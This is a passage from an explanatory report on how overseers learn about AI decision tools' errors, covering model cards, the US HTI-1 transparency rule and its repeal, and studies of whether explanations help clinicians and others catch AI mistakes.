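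Managers like those Salgado-Criado interviewed can move on to aggregate figures once they trust a model, but a doctor has to keep looking at individual patients, which is a poor way to learn about rare errors. In the screening example, about one unflagged patient in 220 is ill, so a doctor who sees 200 unflagged patients has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing none that the tool missed. If she does see one, she may never find out, because the patient goes home and falls ill somewhere else. After a year she might sincerely report that the tool has never missed anyone. To know how often it misses someone, she needs figures from someone who has followed up the patients it didn't flag.

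## Whether model cards, fact labels and training supply that knowledge

Overseers usually get figures on a tool's errors, and warnings about its limits, from a document or a training session.

### Three kinds of document

A model card is a short report that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The card covers intended use, training and test data, performance and ethical concerns, with separate results for different groups of people where relevant. Its readers are mostly developers who may build the model into a product.

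In 2020, Sendak and colleagues proposed the Model Facts label, a single page for clinicians, with food and medicine labels in mind. It covers what an AI tool predicts and for whom, how well the tool performed, how to use it and when not to.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for researchers who publish papers about prediction models. They note the page on which they address each item.

The table compares model cards, fact labels and training, using INFLUENCE, the Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning, as an example. It shows where three facts about the tool could go in each format. The entries are illustrations, not extracts from real documents.

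| Fact about INFLUENCE | Model card | Model Facts label | TRIPOD+AI checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is for planning check-ups, not choosing treatment | Intended use, with treatment listed as out of scope | Directions for use, with a warning about treatment | The page on which the paper states the tool's purpose |
| The original version learned from Dutch patients diagnosed between 2003 and 2006 | Training data | A line on where the data came from | The pages on the source and dates of the data |
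| It underestimated risk in southern Germany | Results by group or setting | Performance at other sites, and perhaps a warning | A page number, but only in a paper about the German test |

A doctor about to use INFLUENCE to choose a treatment needs the warning, and she is most likely to see it on the label. A model card could contain the same warning, but among much that she doesn't need, and a completed checklist would only refer her to a paper. But the label is too short to explain how the researchers dealt with missing records or patients who dropped out, which a hospital statistician would want to know before recommending the tool.

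These differences help to explain why participants in the Dutch interviews found none of the three formats sufficient alone.

All three formats also depend on what the developer puts in them. A box for warnings is little use if it contains only a reminder to exercise clinical judgment. And developers can't supply every figure. The share of a tool's flags that are right depends on how common the illness is among the patients tested, so a company that sells to both screening programmes and specialist clinics can't give one figure that is true for every buyer, and each hospital has to work out its own.

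### The American requirement

The United States has recently tried making such documents compulsory through a rule known as HTI-1. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets the standards for certified health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but according to National Law Review, hospitals and doctors must use certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects what they are paid. When HHS (2023) announced the rule, certified software supported care at more than 96 per cent of American hospitals.

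HTI-1 applied to "predictive decision support interventions". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers technology that supports decisions using relationships derived from training or example data. This would include a program that learned from old records to predict sepsis, but not a reminder based on a published guideline, which was covered by lighter rules.

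From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 facts about it, which ONC called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the change, summarises them:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- what it is for and which patients it is meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
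- how the developers validated it and how well it performs
- how they will maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. The list matches much of what the pathologists and Dutch clinicians asked for, though it omits how the tool's errors compare with the user's own.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the source-attribute requirement, less than a year after it began. The proposal, HTI-5, would have cut 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. After public comment, ONC cut only 14 but still removed the source attributes. It published the final rule on 28 October 2026, with the removal taking effect on 28 December. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that the change removes the attributes for both guideline-based and predictive tools, and the risk-management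 duties for predictive tools.

The requirement will have lasted just under two years.

### ONC's reasons

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and free them to innovate. Nonalgorithmic lists three reasons for the changes to source attributes: clinicians rarely opened the documents during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal rules against discrimination.

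The first reason bears most directly on whether documents inform overseers. According to National Law Review, ONC's evidence is that developers reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers can count how often users open a page, but they also save money if the requirement is removed, so an independent count would be more convincing. The claim is still plausible, because a doctor responding to a sepsis alert has more urgent things to do than look up who funded it.

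Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that the original proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, which is a different claim from low use. Demonstrating clinical utility would require comparing decisions made with and without the documents, and the proposal came only eleven months after January 2025, too soon for much research of that kind. The lack of a demonstrated benefit is therefore weak evidence that the documents have none.

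HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save more than $1.5 billion in compliance costs. That figure covers the whole rule, including the 14 abandoned criteria, so we can't use it to work out what the source attributes cost.

The third reason has a practical problem. Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, as Nonalgorithmic points out, which leaves the rules against discrimination as their only federal safeguard. Those rules apply to the hospital that uses a tool. In a letter opposing the removal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the documents to nutrition labels. Its press release, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency*, argues that losing the documents will make it much harder for hospitals to obey the law on discrimination. A hospital that doesn't know which patients' data a tool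 was trained on has little reason to suspect that it works badly for some patients. The hospital could test the tool on its own patients, but a small hospital may not have enough patients in each group to notice a difference.

### Who the documents were for

The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Its warning about shifting risk and cost from developers to hospitals concerned the privacy and security criteria, which ONC decided to keep. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that other hospital and clinician groups did make that argument about the source attributes, objecting that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves.

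Nonalgorithmic argues that the clinician on a night shift was never the main reader of these documents. Some public comments also said the documents were for the people who buy tools, govern their use and investigate when something goes wrong.

If so, the number of users who opened the documents is a poor measure of their value. Suppose a hospital has 500 clinicians and a committee of five that approves new tools. If only the committee reads the documents, about 1 per cent of possible readers have opened them. But if the committee learns from them that nobody tested a sepsis tool on children, and keeps it off the children's ward, the documents have helped prevent errors there even though the ward's staff never read them.

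Sources differ on what the requirement was meant to do. HHS announced in 2023 that it would give "clinical users" a consistent, baseline set of information about algorithms, so it is fair of ONC to ask whether clinical users looked at it. But AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a guide from an association of health information professionals, says the information would also help organisations judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC's evidence about clinicians doesn't show whether it served that second purpose. The commenters need evidence for their case too, because committees, like doctors, can leave the information unread.

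On balance, the commenters have the better argument about removal. Because bedside staff rarely use the 31 facts, it is reasonable to stop expecting them to read the whole list, and perhaps to show them three. But low use is not enough reason to stop producing the full list, because someone needs it to write the shorter version.

Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model, and keep their own records of the alerts that staff override. A large hospital system can probably insist on such terms, but a rural clinic that buys whatever its record system includes will find it harder. Two clinics that negotiate separately may also get answers that nobody can compare. ONC's own analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings rather than pass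 them on to customers, so hospitals should not expect lower prices.

ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Meanwhile, the United States is dropping a requirement much like the one the EU's AI Act will impose on providers of high-risk tools from December 2027.

### Turning a fact into a habit

A doctor who reads the document still has to work out how to act on it. Cai and colleagues worked out some of this for pathologists in their introductory material for Google's assistant, where they turned one of the assistant's strengths into advice on when to consider its suggestion.

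In the eight-week trial, using the assistant raised accuracy by 7 percentage points among the pathologists who later mentioned this advice, and by 3 points among those who didn't. If the advice caused the whole difference, it led to about four more correct grades in every 100 biopsies, a useful gain from a few pages of reading. But every pathologist received the material, so the trial can't show that the advice was the cause.

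A fair test has to assign the training at random. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did this with members of the public. In one task, participants decided with an AI's help whether poor-quality road images contained a traffic light. The researchers used an algorithm to find the kinds of image where people tended to rely on the AI too much or too little. They trained some participants on examples of each kind, with feedback and a simple rule about when to trust the AI. Accuracy rose by about 5 per cent.

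The same training did not clearly help in a second, question-answering task. Participants who saw the rules as recommendations while they worked, without the training beforehand, did worse and took longer. This suggests that on-screen advice may not be a good substitute for a training session. But spotting traffic lights is easy to learn and a mistake has no consequences for the participant, so the gain from training may not be the same size for pathologists or benefit caseworkers.

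### Learning about one's own errors

Overseers also need to know how good they are at the task themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment in which 249 people worked on logic problems with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. A tutorial that, among other things, showed participants how the advice could be wrong helped these people judge their performance more accurately and rely on the AI more appropriately. But it may have made reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves.

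A course that makes all staff more sceptical will help a caseworker who accepts too many bad recommendations but harm one who rejects too many good ones. Before training staff, an organisation would have to find out who makes which mistake by testing them on cases with known answers. A general introduction to AI may be enough to satisfy the EU's duty on AI literacy, but it can't identify these mistakes.

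The health professionals who tried the stroke tool's tutorial asked for practice with it, and practice cases seem the natural way to teach trainees about both the tool's errors and their own. Choosing the cases is difficult because a set of ordinary ones may include few or none of the tool's errors. Suppose a tool is wrong in one case in 20. If a trainer picks 20 ordinary cases, there is a 36 per cent chance that the tool gets all of them right, and the trainee will then think it never fails. If a fifth of the tool's errors involve a particular weakness, such as crushed tissue, the trainee would need to work through an average of 100 ordinary cases to see one example.

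The trainer can include a larger share of cases where the tool is wrong than the trainee would usually see. With ten errors in 20 cases, she has a good chance of noticing what the errors have in common. But if she returns to work expecting the tool to be wrong half the time, she will reject many correct outputs. The trainer can tell her the true error rate, but she may remember the ten errors better than the number. A sensible course would therefore start with a set full of errors, to teach her what they look like, and then use a longer set with the usual mix, in which the trainer counts the wrong outputs she accepts and the correct ones she rejects.

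## Knowing why the system decided a single case as it did

A caseworker trained on a tool's typical errors still has to decide whether it has made one in a particular file. To do that, she will usually want to know why the tool produced its result for that file.

Doctors also wanted explanations when medical software was new. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians what they would demand of a program that gave advice on diagnosis and treatment. The physicians rated 15 possible demands from −2 to +2. They gave the highest average rating, 1.42, to the program being able to explain its advice, and the second lowest, −0.45, to it never making an incorrect diagnosis.

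This doesn't mean that they cared more about explanations than accuracy. The low-scoring statement was a demand for perfection, and none of the 15 statements involved a choice between a program that explains its advice and one that is right more often. They were also an unusual group, since 85 had enrolled in a course on medical computing and the other 61 all had ties to Stanford's medical school.

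Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Those two aims can conflict for someone who has to check the advice, because a more persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis makes her more likely to accept it.

### The questions people ask

"Why?" can be a request for several different things. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a bank of questions that users might ask about an AI system, based on what existing explanation techniques could answer. They then discussed it with 20 designers and user researchers at IBM. Four of its nine categories concern the system as a whole: its training data, its output, its performance and its overall logic. The other five concern a single case. For a benefits file that a tool has flagged for investigation, a caseworker might ask:

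- Why did the tool flag this file?
- Why did it not clear the file, as it did last year?
- What if the claimant sent in another payslip?
- What would have to change for the tool to clear the file?
- What could change without affecting the flag?

She might also ask which letter or database entry the tool relied on as evidence when it flagged the file. The bank has no separate category for this question, but the designers reported that people who make decisions with AI most often want explanations in order to get further insight or evidence.

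The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" at the top of the categories, and users of every product had asked such questions, typically after a surprising result. A surprised user who asks "why" usually means "why this and not what I expected?" Most techniques explain only the result the system gave. One designer worked on a tool that predicted which clothes would sell. The explanation might be that a pair of jeans would sell badly because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

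The designers ranked "what if" questions low and could recall users asking only three. Few products answered such questions at the time, so users may not have thought to ask them.

People also need to know the reason for a decision so they can choose what to do next. A designer of supply-chain software explained that a manager who sees a late-delivery warning needs to know the cause. She can do nothing about the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call.

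All of this evidence is second-hand, because Liao and colleagues interviewed designers at one company, not the people who use its products. A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), turned the bank into a guide that matches questions to techniques. But *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the bank to study what users need. The bank is therefore better evidence of the range of possible questions than of how often overseers ask each one.

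### Four kinds of explanation

Developers can explain a single output in four main ways, and each suits different questions.

| Kind of explanation | What a caseworker might see | Question it answers best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | How many points each factor added or took away | Why? | Whether the factor should count |
| Highlighted evidence | The line in a letter that mentions a new address | On what evidence? | What the tool made of that line |
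| Similar past cases | Earlier files like this one, and what investigators found | What happened in cases like this? | Whether they are alike in the ways that matter |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would have cleared the file | Why not? What if? | Whether the change is possible or fair |

Feature contributions are easy to calculate for a tool that just adds up points. For a more complicated model, they have to be estimated with a separate technique, for example by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes.

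Highlighting marks the parts of an image or text that most influenced the output. Graders in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted this feature. Highlighting can direct a radiologist to a bright patch on a CT scan, but it doesn't show whether the software has mistaken a harmless calcium deposit for blood.

Showing similar past cases as an explanation suits people who already reason by comparison. One of the IBM designers worked on a tool for natural-resource analysts, who relied heavily on analogies and found similar examples useful. However, the software needs a measure of similarity, and it may match two benefits claims on age, rent and household size even though they differ in the one respect that decides entitlement.

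A counterfactual describes a change that would have produced a different result. There may be several, and the one on the screen may not be the most useful. For example, a caseworker might be told that the tool would have cleared the file if the claimant were ten years older. She can't check or do anything with that, although it might make her wonder why age counts at all.

### A benefits score, point by point

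Consider a simple tool that scores benefits files and flags any that reach 40 points for investigation. One file gets 45:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 10 |
| Change of address | +25 |
| Missing document | +15 |
| Long record | −5 |
| Total | 45 |

The caseworker can see that the change of address raised the score most and that the long record lowered it slightly. Because the tool only adds up points, she can work out what the score would be if a fact were different. It would be 30 if the document were not missing and 20 if the address had not changed, both below the threshold. She therefore has two facts to check, and if either is wrong, the flag should be removed.

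She does have to check them, because the list shows what data the tool had, not whether the data are right. The document may have arrived last week and be in someone else's folder. The "change of address" may be a clerk's correction of a misspelt street name. In either case, the flag would be a mistake even though the tool had calculated correctly.

The list also doesn't show whether a change of address is a good reason to investigate anyone. The 25 points may reflect a real pattern, such as people forgetting to report a lower rent after they move, or they may reflect how investigators chose cases in the past. If investigators used to pick out people who had moved, they would have found more overpayments among them because they looked there more often, and a tool that learned from their records would add points for a change of address. The points would look the same either way, so the caseworker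 needs to know how the developers built the tool.

The list also leaves out anything the tool did not use. If a letter in the file explains that the claimant moved into a refuge to escape a violent partner, the caseworker has to read the letter to find out.

Subtracting points works only because this tool adds them. Suppose a different tool adds 40 points if a file has a change of address, a missing document, or both. With the same starting score and deduction, the total is again 45. A common technique called SHAP estimates contributions by adding the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one makes. Whichever factor comes first gets all 40 points and the other gets none, so each gets 20 on average.

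The caseworker therefore sees two factors worth 20 points each. She finds the missing document, subtracts 20 from 45 and expects the flag to disappear. But the change of address alone triggers the full 40 points, so the score stays at 45. The chart divided the credit fairly between the two factors, but she needed a counterfactual to find out what the score would be if the document were not missing.

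### Clinicians and sepsis treatment

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, observed professionals using explanations of this kind. They presented 24 intensive-care clinicians in the eastern United States with four patient cases from hospital records. Each patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians thought aloud as they decided whether to start, change or stop intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

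Each clinician treated the first patient without AI. For the second, a line of text gave the AI's recommendation. For the third, a chart also showed the five measurements that had contributed most to the AI's description of the patient. For the fourth, a different chart ranked five possible treatments by the AI's estimate of their value and showed how often clinicians had chosen each for similar patients. The researchers had deliberately picked moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done.

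Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with text alone, and said the chart version increased their confidence more. But they chose the AI's full recommendation about 42 per cent of the time with either version. Clinicians who had not seen the recommendation made the same choice 33 per cent of the time. With 24 decisions for each version, the difference between 42 and 33 per cent is about two decisions.

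The study shows that people can like an explanation without following the AI's advice more often. The higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the AI, because everyone saw the versions in the same order. The study also can't show whether decisions improved, because nobody knows which treatment would have been best for these patients, and a clinician who disagreed with the AI may have been right.

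The clinicians' comments suggest why the chart of measurements made so little difference. One had assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in the veins near the heart, then saw that the chart listed blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and spent extra effort guessing where the advice came from. Another could not see why a low value for the same measurement "would lead to starting fluids and not vasopressors", and went against the AI.

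The chart could not have shown the clinician why a patient like this needed fluids. The AI first sorted the patient into one of 750 groups with similar measurements, then recommended whichever of 25 dose combinations had the best estimated results for that group. The chart explained only why the AI had put the patient in a particular group.

The second chart came closer because it compared treatments. One clinician found it the most convincing display because it showed how different decisions had turned out in similar cases. Another dropped a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing that few colleagues had done so. But some objected to seeing what other clinicians had done, partly because novices might copy common mistakes.

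Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how they used the AI:

- Seven made their own decisions throughout, and the AI did not influence them.
- Twelve negotiated, which means that they accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected or postponed others.
- Three either accepted a recommendation completely or ignored it, depending on how sure they were of their own view.
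- Two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

The negotiators used the charts more than the others did. One agreed in principle with a small dose of vasopressor but would have given fluids first and waited a couple of hours. A count of accepted and rejected outputs would record this as a rejection, although the AI had clearly affected the plan. This case also suggests that explanations of treatment advice should cover each part separately, since a clinician may agree with the choice of drug but doubt the dose.

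Eleven participants said they would examine the patient before deciding, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid was likely to help. The AI had no access to such tests. Even a good explanation of its advice could cover only the measurements it had, and the clinicians thought their own measurements were better.

### What emergency dispatchers wanted

Some overseers have much less time. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-person team in Wales that decides when to send doctors and specialist practitioners, often by helicopter, to an emergency. The team watches a list of nearly 2,000 calls a day, about one every 43 seconds, and sends help to around 15 incidents. They read the one-line entry for a call, open the fuller record if the entry looks serious, and then listen in or ask questions before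 deciding.

The researchers spent many hours in the control room and asked staff where an AI tool might help. Staff were reluctant to let it suggest which calls deserved a team. They thought that human oversight of such suggestions would mean something only if the overseer had reviewed the details of the call. At a minimum, they wanted three things with each suggestion:

- a justification for sending a team
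- the source data, including whether the information came from a patient, a paramedic or a passer-by
- the intermediate steps that they would have gone through themselves to reach the same decision

The source matters because "he's not breathing properly" means more from a paramedic than from a frightened stranger across the road. The intermediate steps would let a dispatcher see where she would have judged differently. If the tool went straight from "cyclist hit by van" to "send a helicopter", she would not know whether it had accounted for how far the cyclist was thrown, something she would ask the caller about.

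One dispatcher compared this with asking a colleague, whose answer would be very short and easy to challenge. Staff expected a tool's justifications to be long-winded and its replies to depend on how carefully they worded the question. They also worried that checking its sources would mean giving up control of the screen while it displayed or scrolled through the record.

No such tool existed, so the staff were criticising one they had imagined. A tool built on a modern language model might answer questions more easily than they expected, though a fluent answer may not truly describe how it reached its output. But staff would still be short of time. An explanation with all three parts could take as long to check as the original call, and the staff sensibly concluded that AI should help only with the early steps, such as choosing which calls to open. A wrong suggestion at that stage wastes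 a few seconds of reading, as long as they still look through the rest of the list.

### Causes and reasons

The clinicians and the dispatchers were asking for reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of a decision, such as a medical benefit or a condition in the law. A list of contributions gives only the causes of an output, which are the facts and calculations that produced it.

Even with a very simple program, a doctor can know what caused the advice without knowing the reason behind it. A program might follow the rule that children under eight should not get tetracycline, an antibiotic. If it displays the rule, the doctor knows exactly what caused the advice. The rule exists because the drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but the displayed rule leaves that out. Without knowing this, she has no basis for making an exception when the infection could kill the child and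 no other drug will work, even though stained teeth would be a much smaller harm than death.

In the benefits file, the change of address caused most of the score. It may be a good reason to look at the file, if people who move are overpaid more often. But it does not justify cutting this claimant's payments, because moving house is not against the rules. To cut them, the caseworker would need to find, for example, that the rent had fallen and the claimant had not reported it. The missing document also contributed to the score, but it does justify writing to the claimant to ask for it.

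Overseers who must justify a decision to a patient, an applicant or a manager want reasons. An explanation such as "the computer added 25 points because you moved" would not satisfy a claimant or a tribunal.

One designer interviewed by Liao and colleagues thought that explaining a system's internal workings amounts to saying "this is how I do it, take it or leave it", which doctors dislike. To give doctors reasons, the team's clinical tool instead showed statements from medical papers that matched the patient and supported or opposed a treatment, much as a doctor would look for evidence. A doctor can read those papers, judge them and cite them to a colleague.

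A caseworker still needs to know what caused the tool's output so that she can check the tool, as well as reasons to justify what she does next. If the tool flags a file because of a misspelt street name but displays a sensible paragraph about unreported rent, she loses her best chance of noticing the error.

The tool doesn't have to supply both. In the benefits office, the screen could list the points, link each one to the record behind it, and leave an empty box where the caseworker writes her own reason before she changes anyone's payments. If she can fill the box only by copying the list, she probably has no grounds for the decision apart from the score.

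## Whether explanations help overseers catch errors

A list of points let the caseworker find two facts that might be wrong. People who recommend explanations often expect them to help overseers catch errors in general, and their argument has three premises:

1. An explanation helps an overseer understand how the tool reached its output.
2. An overseer who understands this notices more of the tool's errors.
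3. An overseer who notices an error corrects it.

An overseer could fail to understand an explanation, to recognise the error it reveals, or to act on that error. For example, a radiologist may understand that the software reacted to a bright patch but not realise that the patch is harmless. Or she may realise this and still sign the report because her hospital doesn't let her change it.

Some studies that favour explanations can't show whether they help overseers catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but participants received only correct advice, so the more they agreed with it, the better they did.

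### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most encouraging recent result comes from a radiology study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 patient cases, with scans and a short description. A control group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, a language model that can process images, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

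Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. However, the figures on how often radiologists followed the AI's diagnoses only weakly support this conclusion.

| What the radiologist saw | Cases the AI got right | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
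|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges arise because the AI could give a wrong explanation with a right diagnosis, or a right explanation with a wrong one. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the step-by-step reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. They seem to have gained mostly by accepting more of the right diagnoses. The AI also got one more case right when it reasoned step by step, so a radiologist who copied its answers would have gained 5 points.

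The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three forms of output. They object that this restriction leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. That is true, but the restricted comparison is also the cleanest, because only the form of the output differs.

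When the AI's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 91 per cent of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was sound and 94 per cent of the time if it was not. They may have recognised correct diagnoses on their own, in which case the reasoning was not what helped them.

When the AI was wrong, the list of five diagnoses did the most harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but biased answers removed much of the gain, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

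### Fact-checkers who saw only the evidence

Another study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), found a form of help that did not mislead people when the AI was wrong. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A second AI system had already researched each of the 1,918 sentences. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

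This system was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for the average person. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while people's majority vote was right 71.3 per cent. The researchers therefore left those sentences to people and tested ten ways of helping them.

The AI's explanations, verdicts and confidence scores led people to rely on it too much. Search results and quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. With this help, people and AI together judged 91.3 per cent of all the sentences correctly, up from 89.3 per cent when people had no assistance, or about 38 more correct judgments out of 1,918.

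The AI's reasoning is an argument for a particular verdict. A quotation from a reliable website is evidence about the sentence itself, so someone who sees only the quotation still has to decide what it proves.

### Understanding a model and missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), an older set of experiments, tested the first two premises separately. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, some people saw how the model calculated its price and others saw only the result. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, but its predictions were the same in all versions for nearly every apartment.

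People who could see the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, which supports the first premise. But those who saw the workings of the eight-fact model were the worst, so showing people how a model works helps them understand it only if the model is simple enough.

To test the second premise, the researchers added an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the bathrooms alone added more than $1 million to the price. Participants who could see the model's workings had the information to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to its inflated price than participants who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

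Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In a later experiment, they warned participants when an apartment was unusual, and those who saw the model's workings then did essentially no worse than those who didn't. The short warning therefore helped people catch errors more than showing them how the model worked.

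Explanations can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The review notes, though, that explanations can help when they show people where the model's reasoning differs from their own.

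### Clinicians and a biased model

In the apartment experiments, people had to work out that the model was handling bathrooms badly. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) made the problem more visible. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 without. The explanations highlighted parts of a medical image that had influenced the AI.

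Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used a standard model with its explanations. The researchers also built deliberately biased models. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations plainly showed these models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Even so, accuracy fell by 9.1 points when clinicians used a biased model with its explanations, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

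The explanations didn't necessarily cause the fall, since a biased model can mislead clinicians without them. But they didn't keep clinicians from being misled, even though they showed exactly the kind of flaw that an explanation is supposed to expose.

One reason may be that highlighting an irrelevant feature shows only that the AI had poor grounds for its answer. An 80-year-old with weak bones may still have pneumonia. A clinician who sees the bones highlighted knows she should discount the AI's advice, but she still has to make the diagnosis herself.

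Another study of image explanations found little effect either way. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time when working alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and highlighting. The improvement from adding highlighting was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies in the review with a low risk of bias.

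Some experiments have found that explanations help people resist wrong advice. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. In some tasks, people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation, even though the AI's own answer was also wrong. Explanations therefore sometimes help people catch errors, but too unreliably for a hospital to assume that highlighting will protect patients from a biased model.

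### Better scores without better checking

Favourable studies can also be misleading if the tool is better at the task than the people using it. If explanations persuade people to accept every output, their accuracy rises to match the tool's. A researcher could then report that explanations improved decisions, even though people no longer caught any errors.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used an AI about as accurate as the participants. On three sets of tasks, people and AI together could do better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

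*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found something similar in a visual reasoning task. People benefited mainly from seeing the AI's prediction, and the different kinds of additional support did not significantly affect their accuracy.

People find it hard to improve on an AI that is better than they are at a task, with or without explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary). The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The average does not measure how many errors people caught, but it suggests that organisations should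 find out whether their overseers can improve on the AI's decisions before deciding how to inform them.

### A line through a maze

The strongest reply to these disappointing results is that most explanations don't make the tool's answer easier to check. A path drawn through a maze is an example of an explanation that would.

```
##########
SoooXooooA
###.######
###......B
##########
```

The entrance is at S and the walls are marked with #. An AI recommends exit A and draws its route with the letter o. The route goes through a wall at X, so anyone who follows it can see that it is wrong. The way out is the passage marked with dots, which leads to exit B.

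In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI was right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, its explanation always included a route through a wall.

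In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but not in the mazes of 10 or 25 squares. Checking the route saves people a long search in a large maze but little time in a small one, where they can find the exit almost as quickly themselves.

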